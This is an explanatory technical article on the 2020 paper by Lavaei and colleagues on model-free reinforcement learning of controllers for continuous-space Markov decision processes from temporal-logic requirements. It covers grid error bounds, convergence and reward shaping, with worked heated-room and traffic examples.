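# Controller synthesis for continuous-space Markov decision processes by model-free reinforcement learning: the 2020 paper by Lavaei, Somenzi, Soudjani, Trivedi and Zamani

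## The control problem the 2020 paper set out to solve

Controller synthesis is the automatic construction of a controller, a rule that steers a physical system such as a heating unit or a car so that it meets a stated requirement. The controller reads sensors and issues commands at regular intervals. Engineers who have an accurate mathematical model of the system can often compute a good controller from it. Without a model, a program can still learn a controller by trial and error, but it is then hard to tell how good that controller is. In 2020 Abolfazl Lavaei, Fabio Somenzi, Sadegh Soudjani, Ashutosh Trivedi and Majid Zamani proposed a method that, for one class of tasks, learns a controller without a model and still bounds how far it falls short of the best possible controller.

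Their first example is a heated room. Lavaei, Somenzi and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Controller Synthesis for Continuous-Space MDPs via Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, ask for a controller that keeps the temperature between 19 and 21 °C for ten time steps. It is −1 °C outside, the heater is at 50 °C, and at each step the controller picks one of ten heater settings between 0.03 and 0.57. The temperature $x$ then moves according to

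$$x(k+1) = (1 - 0.022 - 0.05\,\nu(k))\,x(k) + 0.05 \cdot 50\,\nu(k) - 0.022 + 0.3162\,\varsigma(k)$$

where $\nu$ is the heater setting and $\varsigma$ is a random disturbance. From 20 °C, the lowest setting leads on average to about 19.6 °C at the next step and the highest to about 20.4 °C. The disturbance typically adds or removes another 0.3 °C or so, which means that even a perfect controller will sometimes let the room drift out of the band. The learner never sees this equation. The authors use it to simulate the room, and to work out afterwards how well the learner could have done.

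The room is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the chosen action. The state is the temperature and the action is the heater setting. Temperature is a real number, so there are uncountably many states between 19 and 21, which makes the room a continuous-space MDP. The authors assume a finite set of actions, since a digital controller can send only finitely many different commands. A policy, or controller, is a rule that picks an action based on the current state and, where needed, the time step. A policy's success probability is the long-run fraction of repeated runs in which the temperature stays in the band. The aim is to find a policy that makes this probability as high as possible.

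In reinforcement learning, a learner searches for a good policy by acting, observing the next state and receiving a numerical reward. It gradually comes to favour the actions that lead to more reward. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish model-based learners, which estimate the transition probabilities and then solve the resulting model, from model-free learners, which skip that estimate. Q-learning, a popular model-free algorithm, keeps an estimate of the future reward for each pair of state and action and updates it after every step. This saves memory, because the learner doesn't store transition probabilities, and it requires no equations for the system. But the basic algorithm keeps its estimates in a table, which cannot have a row for every state in a continuous range, such as the real numbers between 19 and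 21.

### Writing the requirement down

Someone has to choose the rewards a reinforcement learner is trained on. In his seminar talk *Reinforcement Learning and Formal Requirements*, Trivedi argued that this step is error-prone because non-experts often have to translate a requirement into rewards by hand and under time pressure. He favours stating the requirement in a formal logic and deriving the reward from it mechanically.

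The usual choice is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for checking computer programs. The user labels states, for example as "in band" or "charger", so that a run of the system becomes a sequence of labels. Formulas combine these labels using "and", "or" and "not", and the time operators "next", "until", "always" and "eventually". The formula "$a$ until $b$" is true of a run if $b$ holds at some step and $a$ holds at every step before it. In a typical LTL requirement given by Hahn and colleagues, a robot must eventually reach the goal region and stay there, and must never enter a trap.

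Co-safe LTL is the fragment of LTL in which every successful run has a finite beginning that already guarantees success. For example, "stay off the stairs until you reach the kitchen" is co-safe, because once the robot reaches the kitchen without having touched the stairs, nothing it does later can undo the success. The grammar ensures this property by allowing "not" only directly in front of a label and by leaving out "always". Each co-safe formula can be monitored by a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the labels one step at a time and changes state accordingly. The automaton has one accepting state, which it never leaves once it gets there.

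Omega-regular requirements form a much larger class. They are the requirements on infinite runs that a Büchi automaton can recognise. A Büchi automaton accepts a run if the run takes it through an accepting state infinitely often. "Always return to the charger" is an example. The class contains all of LTL and a little more, such as "the lamp is on at every second step, whatever it does in between", which no LTL formula expresses.

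On which side does the heated room fall? "Always stay between 19 and 21 °C" is not co-safe, because ten thousand good readings leave open what the next one will be. The time limit changes this. Ten steps give eleven readings, counting the one at the start, and the requirement becomes

$$b \wedge \bigcirc b \wedge \bigcirc^2 b \wedge \dots \wedge \bigcirc^{10} b$$

where $b$ stands for "in band" and $\bigcirc^j$ for "$j$ steps from now". There is no "always" left in it. The automaton for this formula is just a counter. It starts at zero, moves up by one with each good reading, accepts at eleven, and drops into a permanent failure state at the first bad reading, so thirteen states are enough. Lavaei and colleagues treat time limits in general this way, by unrolling the automaton of a formula over the steps allowed. The count also tells the policy how many steps remain, which can matter for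 the choice of action.

Such a counter doesn't work for the charger, because no finite log of the robot's movements can show whether it will keep returning forever. It may stop after a thousand visits or start after none. The formula also doesn't limit the time between returns. As Hahn and colleagues point out, a policy that surely makes progress every ten steps is better than one that has a one-half probability of making progress at every step and otherwise never makes any. One can replace the endless task with a bounded one, as Jones, Aksaray and colleagues (2015) do in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning*, where a simulated robot has to visit certain regions every 4 time units over a mission of 100 units. But that task is finite again and doesn't constrain what the robot does after the mission ends.

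### What was available before 2020

One line of research started from a known model and simplified it. *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Lavaei, Soudjani and colleagues, 2021) surveys this method, which divides the state space into cells and represents each cell by one point. The method then computes the probability of moving from each point into every cell under every action. The result is a finite MDP, called a finite abstraction of the original system. Standard algorithms find the best policy for the finite MDP, and the engineer applies that policy to the real system by looking up which cell the current state is in. The method is attractive because theorems limit how much the success probability can differ between the finite and the continuous system.

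Soudjani, Gevaerts and Abate (2014) implemented this method in a software tool, *FAUST²*. The user enters the number of time steps and the largest error they will accept, and the software chooses a grid fine enough to meet that limit. The user must also supply the system's full transition law, as a file or a set of matrices, so someone without the equations of the room cannot use the tool.

The second difficulty is the size of the table of transition probabilities. With cells 0.01 °C wide, the room has 200 cells and ten actions, so the table has 200 × 10 × 200 = 400,000 entries, which is manageable. A system with seven state variables, such as the car model in the 2020 paper, has ten million cells even if each variable is divided into only ten intervals. With ten actions, its table would need $10^{15}$ entries, each a seven-dimensional integral that a computer has to evaluate numerically.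 Researchers had found ways to avoid the grid, such as barrier certificates, which are functions whose values bound the probability of reaching an unsafe region. According to Lavaei and colleagues, the grid-free methods available at the time still required exact knowledge of how the states evolve. Grids are still used. *Maximizing Reach-Avoid Probabilities for Linear Stochastic Systems via Control Architectures* (2026), for example, builds its abstraction from hypercubes and represents each one by its centre.

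The other line of work started from learning. In *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014) took an MDP with unknown transition probabilities, combined it with an automaton for an LTL formula, and derived the reward from the automaton. They stated that the method is guaranteed to find a policy that succeeds with probability one whenever such a policy exists. Hahn and colleagues, including Somenzi and Trivedi, later showed that this kind of reward can miss the best policy, and proposed a different automaton that avoids the problem. Their results cover every omega-regular requirement, but only for MDPs with finitely many states.

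In *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance*, Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2019) move closer to physical systems by also treating continuous states. Their method learns a policy from an LTL formula without a model, and they prove that for finite MDPs it converges to a policy with the highest probability of satisfying the formula. For continuous states they use neural networks and report experiments in which the learner finds satisfying policies. They prove no theorem for this case and remark that theoretical guarantees are not possible in general for uncountable state spaces. They also consider dividing the state space into cells and learning on those, but object that a coarse grid distorts the system and a fine one makes learning slow.

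Jones and colleagues took that shortcut in 2015. They ran Q-learning on a partitioned continuous space, with time-bounded requirements, and proved convergence. The proof assumes that the partitioned system is itself an MDP, which is usually not quite true. Suppose one cell covers 19.0 to 19.2 °C. A room at 19.01 is more likely to fall out of the band than one at 19.19, and earlier readings give some information about where in the cell the temperature is. So the next cell depends on more than the current cell and the action. The learner may still converge, but the proof does not bound how far the result is from the best policy for the real room. The same problem affects any learner that observes a continuous system through cells, including the one in the 2020 paper. Kara (2021), in *Q-Learning for MDPs with General Spaces*, addressed this by treating the cell as a partial observation of the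 true state.

### The problem as the authors state it

Lavaei and colleagues posted their paper on arXiv in March 2020 and published it in April at ICCPS, the International Conference on Cyber-Physical Systems (pages 98–107). The five authors work in computer science and electrical engineering. Three of them had contributed to the two lines of research, Soudjani to the abstraction tool and Somenzi and Trivedi to learning from omega-regular requirements.

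The problem they set has these ingredients:

- a continuous-space MDP whose dynamics and noise distribution are unknown
- a number $\mathscr{H}$, the Lipschitz constant, which the user does know
- a co-safe LTL formula $\phi$ and a time limit $T$
- a margin $m$, which the user picks in advance

The task is to find a policy $\rho$ whose probability of satisfying $\phi$ within $T$ steps is at most $m$ below the best that any policy $\rho'$ could achieve:

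$$\mathbb{P}(\rho \text{ satisfies } \phi \text{ within } T) \;\geq\; \max_{\rho'} \mathbb{P}(\rho' \text{ satisfies } \phi \text{ within } T) - m$$

If the best possible controller kept the room temperature in its band with probability 0.97 and the user chose a margin of 0.05, any policy that succeeds with probability 0.92 or more would be acceptable. The user does not need to know that the best probability is 0.97.

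The Lipschitz constant is what makes a guarantee conceivable at all. Write $t(x' \mid x, \nu)$ for the probability density of the next state $x'$ when the current state is $x$ and the action is $\nu$. The assumption is that

$$|t(x' \mid x, \nu) - t(x' \mid y, \nu)| \leq \mathscr{H}\,\|x - y\|$$

for all states $x$, $y$ and $x'$ and every action. In words, two nearby temperatures must lead to similar predictions for the next step, and $\mathscr{H}$ limits how different the predictions can be. Without a limit of this kind, the room could behave one way at 20.001 °C and quite another way at 20.002 °C, and no finite amount of experience would reveal it.

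For linear systems with normally distributed noise, Lavaei and colleagues give a formula for $\mathscr{H}$ that requires only an upper bound on the coefficients that carry the state forward and a lower bound on the strength of the noise. An engineer might plausibly have both without knowing the exact dynamics. For other systems, they suggest estimating the density $t$ from sampled runs and computing its steepest slope numerically. This seems less satisfying, because an estimated constant is not a proven upper bound, so the guarantee is only as good as the estimate. An estimate of $t$ is also already a model of the system, which model-free learning was supposed to make unnecessary.

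The requirement is also much narrower than the omega-regular class that Somenzi and Trivedi had handled for finite MDPs. The 2020 problem covers the ten-step room and a robot that must reach the kitchen within a minute, but not the robot that must keep returning to its charger indefinitely.

Lavaei and colleagues say that they provide, "for the first time", a reinforcement learning approach with convergence guarantees for MDPs with uncountable state sets. Taken literally, this claim is too broad, because Shah and Xie (2018), in *Q-learning with Nearest Neighbors*, had already proved convergence for a form of Q-learning on continuous states under a similar Lipschitz assumption. They also showed that, for well-behaved systems with $d$ state variables, roughly $1/\varepsilon^{d+3}$ samples are enough to reach accuracy $\varepsilon$. The 2020 guarantee includes no such bound and describes only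 the policy that learning approaches in the limit. But Shah and Xie's learner maximises a discounted sum of rewards, in which later rewards count for less, and their theorem does not cover temporal logic or the probability of completing a task. Elsewhere in the paper, Lavaei and colleagues make the narrower claim that theirs is the first learning approach for unknown continuous-space MDPs with quantitative guarantees on the satisfaction of properties, which is much easier to defend.

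## Replacing the continuous system with a finite grid, and the error this causes

Lavaei and colleagues use the same kind of finite abstraction as the model-based methods and bound the error it causes. In the room, for example, the cells can be 0.01 °C wide, each represented by its midpoint. The grid size $\delta$ is the largest distance between two points in the same cell, here 0.01.

The representative points are the states of a finite MDP, and its actions are the same ten heater settings. To take one step in it, start exactly at a representative point, say 20.005 °C, apply a heater setting, and let the room's real dynamics produce the next temperature. Then round that temperature to the representative point of its cell. The probability of moving from point $\bar x_i$ to point $\bar x_j$ under action $\nu$ is therefore

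$$\hat T(\bar x_j \mid \bar x_i, \nu) = \int_{X_j} t(x' \mid \bar x_i, \nu)\, dx'$$

where $X_j$ is the cell around $\bar x_j$. In the room, the disturbance spreads this probability so widely that no single cell gets more than about 1.3%. Whatever falls outside the band goes to a failure state that the MDP never leaves.

Earlier methods computed a table of all these probabilities. Lavaei and colleagues can't, because they don't know $t$, but the finite MDP is well defined even without the table. They round each sensor reading before passing it to the learner, so 20.013 °C becomes 20.015 °C. The learner keeps one value for each combination of cell, action and progress on the task. The finished policy applies the same action everywhere in a cell.

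### The error bound

Take any policy that chooses its actions by cell. Its success probability on the continuous system differs from its success probability on the finite MDP by at most

$$\varepsilon = T\,\delta\,\mathscr{H}\,\mathscr{L}$$

where $T$ is the number of steps, $\mathscr{H}$ is the Lipschitz constant and $\mathscr{L}$ is the volume (the Lebesgue measure) of the set that the requirement refers to. Lavaei and colleagues take this bound from Soudjani and Abate (2013), in *Adaptive and Sequential Gridding Procedures*, who in turn credit an earlier paper.

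The derivation is short. Let $V_k(x)$ be the probability of staying in the band $A$ from step $k$ to the end, starting from temperature $x$. At the last step it equals 1 everywhere in the band. Before that,

$$V_k(x) = \int_A V_{k+1}(x')\, t(x' \mid x, \nu)\, dx'.$$

Now replace $x$ by another point $y$ of the same cell and keep the action. Since $V_{k+1}$ is never more than 1, the integral changes by at most

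$$\int_A |t(x' \mid x, \nu) - t(x' \mid y, \nu)|\, dx' \;\leq\; \mathscr{H}\,\|x-y\|\,\mathscr{L} \;\leq\; \delta\,\mathscr{H}\,\mathscr{L}.$$

Rounding the state once adds an error of at most $\delta\mathscr{H}\mathscr{L}$. The volume $\mathscr{L}$ appears because small discrepancies at each possible next state add up over the whole set. The factor $T$ appears because rounding happens at every step and, in the worst case, all the errors have the same sign.

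The argument also requires that no cell straddle the edge of the band. *Dynamic Bayesian Networks as Formal Abstractions of Structured Stochastic Processes* (Soudjani, Abate and Majumdar, 2015) includes an extra error term for cells that do. The 2020 theorem has no such term, so the grid lines have to follow the borders of the labelled regions. This is easy in the room example but impossible for a round obstacle, which rectangular cells cannot tile exactly.

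### The paper's numbers

For a linear system with normally distributed noise, Lavaei and colleagues compute

$$\mathscr{H} = \sum_{i,j} \frac{2\,|a_{ij}|}{\sigma_i\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the coefficient that carries state variable $j$ into the next value of variable $i$, and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the noise on variable $i$. The room has one variable. Its coefficient is $0.978 - 0.05\nu$, which is never more than 0.978, so

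$$\mathscr{H} = \frac{2 \cdot 0.978}{0.3162\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 2.468.$$

With ten steps and a grid size of 0.01, this gives 0.2468, the value of $\varepsilon$ that the paper prints.

Their other small example is a 500-metre stretch of road with two entries and one exit. A traffic light controls one entry and lets in six vehicles per step when it is green. Three more vehicles arrive through the other entry. The number of vehicles $x$ follows

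$$x(k+1) = 0.39\,x(k) + 6\,\nu(k) + 3 + 1.9494\,\varsigma(k)$$

where $\nu$ is 1 for green and 0 for red. The controller has to keep $x$ below 20 for ten steps of 6.48 seconds, so for about a minute. Here $\mathscr{H}$ is about 0.160, and $\varepsilon$ at a grid size of 0.01 is 0.0160, again as printed.

But both values match only if $\mathscr{L} = 1$. The room's band has length 2, and the road's safe set, from 0 to 20 vehicles, has length 20, so the formula as written would give 0.49 for the room and 0.32 for the road.

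Lavaei and colleagues don't explain this. Judging from the formulas, the likely reason is that this $\mathscr{H}$ already includes the integral over the next state. The derivation needs a bound on $\int |t(x' \mid x,\nu) - t(x' \mid y,\nu)|\,dx'$. For normal noise and one variable, that integral is at most $2|a|/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$ times $|x - y|$, and the coefficient of $|x - y|$ is exactly the paper's formula. Multiplying by $\mathscr{L}$ would then count the integral twice. The units agree with this reading. The formula gives a number per degree, so multiplying it by $\delta$ gives a pure number, as a probability must be. Multiplying by $\mathscr{L}$ as well would give a result in degrees.

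The paper defines the constant by comparing densities at a single next state. Under that definition, the constant is $|a|/(\sigma^2\sqrt{2\pi e})$, as Soudjani, Abate and Majumdar compute it, which gives 2.37 for the room and 0.0248 for the road. With the true lengths 2 and 20, $\varepsilon$ would then be 0.47 and 0.050. The printed errors are smaller than these, and they appear to be valid.

### How much the guarantee is worth

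The error affects the learned policy twice. Let $p$ be the best success probability in the real room and $\hat p$ the best in the finite MDP. Repeating the derivation with the best action at every step gives $\hat p \ge p - \varepsilon$. If learning finds the best policy for the finite MDP, moving that policy to the real room lowers its success probability by at most another $\varepsilon$. The policy therefore succeeds with probability at least $p - 2\varepsilon$, and a user who wants this guarantee to be within $m$ of $p$ has to choose $\varepsilon = m/2$.

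For the two small examples, Lavaei and colleagues also computed $\hat p$ from the full equations. They report that the best probability on the continuous system lies within $\varepsilon$ of $\hat p$. The upper end of this interval is 1 in every case.

| Grid size | Room: $\varepsilon$ | Room: lower end | Road: $\varepsilon$ | Road: lower end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.2468 | 0.7285 | 0.0160 | 0.9835 |
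| 0.02 | 0.4936 | 0.4817 | 0.0319 | 0.9676 |
| 0.05 | 1.2339 | 0 | 0.0798 | 0.9197 |
| 0.1 | 2.4678 | 0 | 0.1596 | 0.8399 |
| 0.2 | 4.9357 | 0 | 0.3193 | 0.6802 |

At grid sizes of 0.05 and above, the room's $\varepsilon$ exceeds 1, so the guarantee gives no information, as the authors acknowledge. The road's $\varepsilon$ is much smaller because its noise is larger and its state carries over less from one step to the next.

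This table does not match the theorem in the same paper, which puts the two best probabilities within $2\varepsilon$ of each other, not $\varepsilon$. Using $2\varepsilon$ would lower the first entry for the room from 0.7285 to 0.4817. It would also weaken the learned policy's guarantee to $3\varepsilon$, since moving the policy to the real room adds another $\varepsilon$ of error. The argument above shows that the gap between the best probabilities is at most $\varepsilon$, so the theorem's bound is looser than necessary, and the table and the $2\varepsilon$ guarantee for the policy both hold.

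The bound is even looser. As the grid size goes from 0.01 to 0.2, the best probability in the room's finite MDP only falls from 0.9753 to 0.9743, while $\varepsilon$ rises from 0.25 to 4.9. Two simple changes would tighten the bound. Using the midpoint of each cell as its representative point puts every state in the cell within $\delta/2$ of that point, which halves the bound. Because $V$ lies between 0 and 1, at most half of the integral of $|t(x' \mid x, \nu) - t(x' \mid y, \nu)|$ can contribute to the error, which halves the bound again. With both changes, the room's $\varepsilon$ at a grid size of 0.01 falls to about 0.06 and the lower end of the probability range rises to about 0.91.

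### Choosing the grid

A user can also start from the error they will accept and solve for the grid size:

$$\delta = \frac{\varepsilon}{T\,\mathscr{H}\,\mathscr{L}}$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ in the room, again with $\mathscr{L} = 1$, this gives $\delta \approx 0.0004$ °C and about 4,900 cells. That is far finer than a household thermometer can measure, but the grid is small for a computer. A table of transition probabilities would have about 240 million entries, whereas the learner needs only about 49,000 values for each time step, one per cell and action. The grid must get finer in proportion to the length of the task. An hour of traffic takes 556 steps, which would raise the road's $\varepsilon$ from 0.016 to 0.89 on the 0.01 grid.

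More state variables are a much bigger problem. Suppose there are several identical rooms, each with its own heater and disturbance. With $n$ rooms, $\mathscr{H}$ is $n$ times as large, so $\delta$ must be $n$ times smaller. The sides of each cell must also be $\sqrt{n}$ times shorter than $\delta$, because $\delta$ is measured along the diagonal. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, two rooms need about 195 million cells and three need about $1.7 \times 10^{13}$. Model-free learning avoids a transition table, whose size grows with the square of the number of cells, but it still has to handle all the cells.

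People who know the system's equations can use a smaller grid. Soudjani and Abate start with a coarse grid and refine it only where the local error is large. The 2015 paper by Soudjani and colleagues uses the fact that each variable often depends on only a few others. In an example with four variables, a uniform grid needs 290,000 intervals per variable and a table of $4.8 \times 10^{43}$ entries. Their method needs 8,500 intervals and $1.8 \times 10^{12}$ entries, or about 8 gigabytes. Both approaches require detailed knowledge of the transition law, which is unavailable in the 2020 setting.

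### Where the Lipschitz constant comes from

The calculations so far assume that $\mathscr{H}$ is known. For a linear system, rough limits on the parameters are enough to bound it. An engineer who knows only that the room's coefficient is at most 1 and the noise is at least 0.2 °C gets $\mathscr{H} \leq 3.99$. The grid for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ then has about 8,000 cells instead of 4,900, which seems an acceptable increase when the equation is unknown.

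The lower limit on the noise is essential, however, because no finite $\mathscr{H}$ exists without noise. With a tenth of the actual noise, $\mathscr{H}$ would be ten times as large and the room would need about 49,000 cells, even though a room with less noise is easier to control.

For nonlinear systems with additive noise, Lavaei and colleagues obtain $\mathscr{H}$ by multiplying the Lipschitz constant of the noise density by that of the dynamics. This calculation assumes that the noise distribution is known, although they describe it as unknown in their problem statement.

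Their alternative, estimating $t$ from sampled runs, relies on kernel density estimation, which puts a small bump around every observed pair of current and next state and adds the bumps up. The search for the steepest slope can then go wrong in at least two ways:

- The search runs over single next states, so it yields the constant that has to be multiplied by the true volume. Using it with $\mathscr{L} = 1$, as in the printed examples, would give the road an $\varepsilon$ of 0.0025 at a grid size of 0.01, about six times too small to match the printed value and with no proof behind it.
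- The bumps smooth the density and flatten its slopes. If each bump is a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 °C in both directions, the room's estimate settles near 1.98 instead of 2.37, however many samples there are. An underestimate of $\mathscr{H}$ makes the guarantee look better than it is.

Narrower bumps reduce the flattening but make the estimate noisier, so the number of samples must grow as the bumps shrink. In *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems*, Zhang and Soudjani (2025) show that the error in the estimated constant shrinks like $n^{-1/(3+d)}$, where $n$ is the number of samples and $d$ the number of state variables, if the transition density is smooth with bounded second and mixed third derivatives. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes 10,000 times as much data with one variable and $10^{10}$ times as much with seven. Their asymptotic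 guarantee drops terms that vanish as $n$ grows, so it does not certify an estimate from any finite set of samples.

### Does Q-learning converge on rounded readings?

The main theorem of the 2020 paper is an asymptotic guarantee. If $T\delta\mathscr{H}\mathscr{L} \leq \varepsilon$, then a convergent model-free algorithm such as Q-learning, run on the rounded observations with a reward derived from the automaton, converges to a policy within $2\varepsilon$ of optimal. The proof combines the known result that Q-learning converges to an optimal policy on any finite MDP, given enough exploration and suitable step sizes, with the known bound on the error from replacing the continuous system with a finite one.

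A learner in a real room does not interact with the finite MDP, because each step starts at the room's actual temperature rather than at a cell's representative point. In the 19.0 to 19.2 °C cell of the coarsest grid in the table, even at the highest heater setting, the next reading falls below the band with probability 7.6% from 19.01 °C and 2.4% from 19.19 °C. So, as with the 2015 learner of Jones and colleagues, the sequence of cells is not a Markov process, which the classical convergence theorems assume.

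Kara, Naci Saldi and Serdar Yüksel treat the cell as a partial observation and prove that Q-learning on the rounded readings converges to the solution of a finite MDP. This MDP differs from the one built from representative points because its transition probabilities are averages over each cell, weighted by how often the system visits each part of the cell during exploration.

The proof by Kara and his co-authors requires a fixed exploration policy under which the system settles into a single long-run distribution and the learner tries every action in every cell infinitely often. The step size must also shrink with the number of visits in a particular way. If, in addition, the cost and the transition law vary continuously with the state, the learned policy approaches the best one as the cells shrink. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Continuous-Space Stochastic Games*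 (Altabaa, Yongacoglu and Yüksel, 2023) relies on the same result for several learners that share one environment. With stronger continuity assumptions, Kara and his co-authors also bound the loss for a given grid. On a bounded state space with $d$ variables and $M$ suitably chosen cells, the bound shrinks like $M^{-1/d}$.

These theorems don't directly repair the 2020 proof, because they concern costs that accumulate forever, with later costs discounted by a factor $\beta < 1$ per step. The 2020 learner runs short episodes and collects an undiscounted reward. Setting $\beta$ to 1 doesn't help, since the bounds have $1-\beta$ in the denominator and grow without limit as $\beta$ approaches 1. Also, a room simulation that restarts every ten steps need not settle into a long-run distribution.

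Still, the gap looks repairable. If every episode starts the same way and exploration follows a fixed rule based on the cell and the step number, then the temperature has a fixed distribution within each cell at each step. Q-learning with a separate table for each step should converge to the solution of a finite model that averages over these distributions. The temperatures being averaged all lie within $\delta$ of each other, so the derivation of $\varepsilon$ still holds. Neither paper carries out this argument. The argument also doesn't cover the common practice of exploring less as the policy improves, because the distributions within the cells then shift during learning.

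A simulator avoids the difficulty because, after each step, the program can move the simulated temperature to the representative point of its cell and continue from there. The samples then come from the finite MDP that the theorem describes, so the classical convergence results apply, and the programmer still doesn't have to compute any transition probabilities. This can't be done with a real room, because its temperature would have to be set to exactly the representative value, such as 20.005 °C, before the next step.

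## Turning the requirement into a reward, and what the learned controllers did

Q-learning maximises whatever reward it receives, so the convergence theorem is only useful if the reward measures success at the task. Lavaei and colleagues derive such a reward from the automaton by placing a small program, which they call an interpreter, between the system and the learner.

In a training episode for the heated room, the learner picks a heater setting, the room moves to a new temperature, and the program rounds the reading to its cell. The interpreter looks up the cell's label, here "in band", and advances the automaton by one state. The learner then receives the cell and the new automaton state, and picks the next setting. When the automaton reaches its accepting state, the interpreter gives a reward of 1 and the episode ends. Every other step gives a reward of 0. After a reading outside the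 band, no reward is possible for the rest of the episode.

The learner needs to see the automaton state because the right action can depend on it. A robot that has to visit A and then B may have to leave the same spot in different directions before and after it has visited A. Lavaei and his co-authors therefore combine the finite MDP and the automaton into a product MDP, whose states are pairs $(x, q)$ of a cell $x$ and an automaton state $q$. Write $L(x)$ for the label of the cell and $\mathrm{next}(q, L(x))$ for the automaton state that follows $q$ on that label. The transition probabilities are

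$$T_\star\big((x,q),\nu,(x',q')\big) = \begin{cases} \hat T(x' \mid x, \nu) & \text{if } q' = \mathrm{next}(q, L(x)) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The automaton adds no randomness. The reward is 1 for a transition from a non-accepting automaton state into the accepting one, and 0 for every other transition.

Since the automaton never leaves its accepting state, a run can collect this reward at most once. A run's total reward is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, so the expected total reward equals the probability of success. A policy that maximises the expected total reward on the product MDP therefore also maximises the success probability on the finite MDP.

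This would not be true if later rewards counted for less. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a policy that succeeds 90% of the time after ten steps would score $0.9 \cdot 0.9^{10} \approx 0.31$. A riskier policy that succeeds only 60% of the time, but after five steps, would score 0.35 and win. The learner therefore has to work without discounting, and its update after each step is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big)$$

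where $s$ and $s'$ are the old and new product states, $a$ is the action, $r$ is the reward and $\alpha$ is the step size. Many convergence proofs rely on discounting, but a time limit can take its place. Lavaei, Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Reinforcement Learning for Discrete-Time Stochastic Control Systems*, a follow-up to the 2020 paper, point out that Q-learning converges without a discount if the rewards stop after a fixed number of steps. The usual conditions still apply: enough exploration, and step sizes that add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number.

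### Paying for partial progress

This reward is hard to learn from because it arrives so late. If all table entries start at zero, every update before the first success leaves them at zero, and the learner has no reason to prefer one action over another. The first success then changes only the entry for the final step. Each time the learner repeats the same path, the change spreads back through the table by about one more step.

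Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards to speed this up. In the 2020 paper these rewards depend on how close the automaton is to acceptance. Let $d(q)$ be the smallest number of transitions that lead from automaton state $q$ to the accepting state, and let $d_{\max}$ be one more than the largest finite value of $d$. States with no path to acceptance get $d = d_{\max}$. Each distance then has a potential

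$$P(d) = \begin{cases} \kappa\,\dfrac{d - d(q_0)}{1 - d_{\max}} & \text{for } d > 0 \\ 1 & \text{for } d = 0 \end{cases}$$

where $q_0$ is the initial automaton state and $\kappa$ is a number that the user chooses. The shaped reward for a transition from $q$ to $q'$ is $P(d(q')) - P(d(q))$. Over a whole run these differences cancel except for the first and last potentials, and since $P(d(q_0)) = 0$, the total is just the potential of the state in which the run ends.

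For example, the task "reach A, then B, and never touch C on the way" can be written as the co-safe formula $\neg C \;\mathsf{U}\; (A \wedge (\neg C \;\mathsf{U}\; B))$, where $\mathsf{U}$ means "until" and $\neg$ means "not". The initial state is two transitions from acceptance, so $d(q_0) = 2$. After A the distance is 1. Touching C makes success impossible, which gives $d_{\max} = 3$. With $\kappa = 0.1$, the potentials are 0 at the start, 0.05 after A, 1 after B and −0.05 after C. The robot therefore receives a reward of 0.05 for reaching A and another 0.95 for then reaching B. The reward for touching C is −0.05 before reaching A and −0.10 after.

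The learner now gets a signal when it reaches A, even if it has never found B. But the automaton only registers labels, so the learner still gets no signal while the robot is on its way to A. The potential also doesn't reflect how hard each stage is. Lavaei and colleagues expect the plain reward to work as well as the shaped one, or better, on some systems.

### Why κ has to be small

The shaped reward also pays for failures that got part of the way, and this can change which policy looks best. Suppose policy 1 succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise touches C. Policy 2 succeeds 88% of the time and otherwise reaches A and gets no further before the episode ends. Their shaped values are

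$$V_1 = 0.90 - 0.10 \cdot \frac{\kappa}{2}, \qquad V_2 = 0.88 + 0.12 \cdot \frac{\kappa}{2}.$$

| | Success probability | Shaped value, $\kappa = 0.1$ | Shaped value, $\kappa = 0.4$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy 1 | 0.90 | 0.895 | 0.880 |
| Policy 2 | 0.88 | 0.886 | 0.904 |

With $\kappa = 0.4$ a learner would settle on the worse policy. The order changes at $\kappa \approx 0.18$.

Shaping leaves the set of best policies unchanged if $\kappa$ is small enough, according to a theorem in the paper. The proof compares the best policy, with success probability $p_1$, to the next-best one, with $p_2$. In the worst case, all failures of the best policy end at the lowest potential, $P(d_{\max})$, and all failures of the next-best policy end at the highest potential a failure can have, $P(1)$. These potentials differ by $\kappa$, so the best policy remains the best whenever $\kappa < p_1 -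 p_2$.

In the example this limit is 0.02, far below the value at which the order changes. The limit is unknown during learning, because it depends on the success probabilities being learned. On a fine grid it can be tiny, because two policies for the room that differ only in the heater setting for one rarely visited cell at one time step have almost the same success probability.

The same inequality gives a more usable guarantee, which isn't in the paper. Any policy with the highest shaped value has a success probability on the finite MDP at most $\kappa$ below the best. A user who picks $\kappa = 0.01$ loses at most one percentage point, on top of the $2\varepsilon$ from the grid, and doesn't need to know the gap.

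### What happens at the end of an episode

The standard result on reward shaping has no limit like this. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one can add a reward of the form

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to any MDP without changing its best policies, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\Phi$ is any potential function on the states. They also showed that no other form is safe for every MDP. Part of the motivation was a failed experiment with a simulated bicycle, which Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides, recounts. The researchers rewarded the learner for riding towards the goal and didn't punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. With potential differences and no discounting, a full circle earns nothing.

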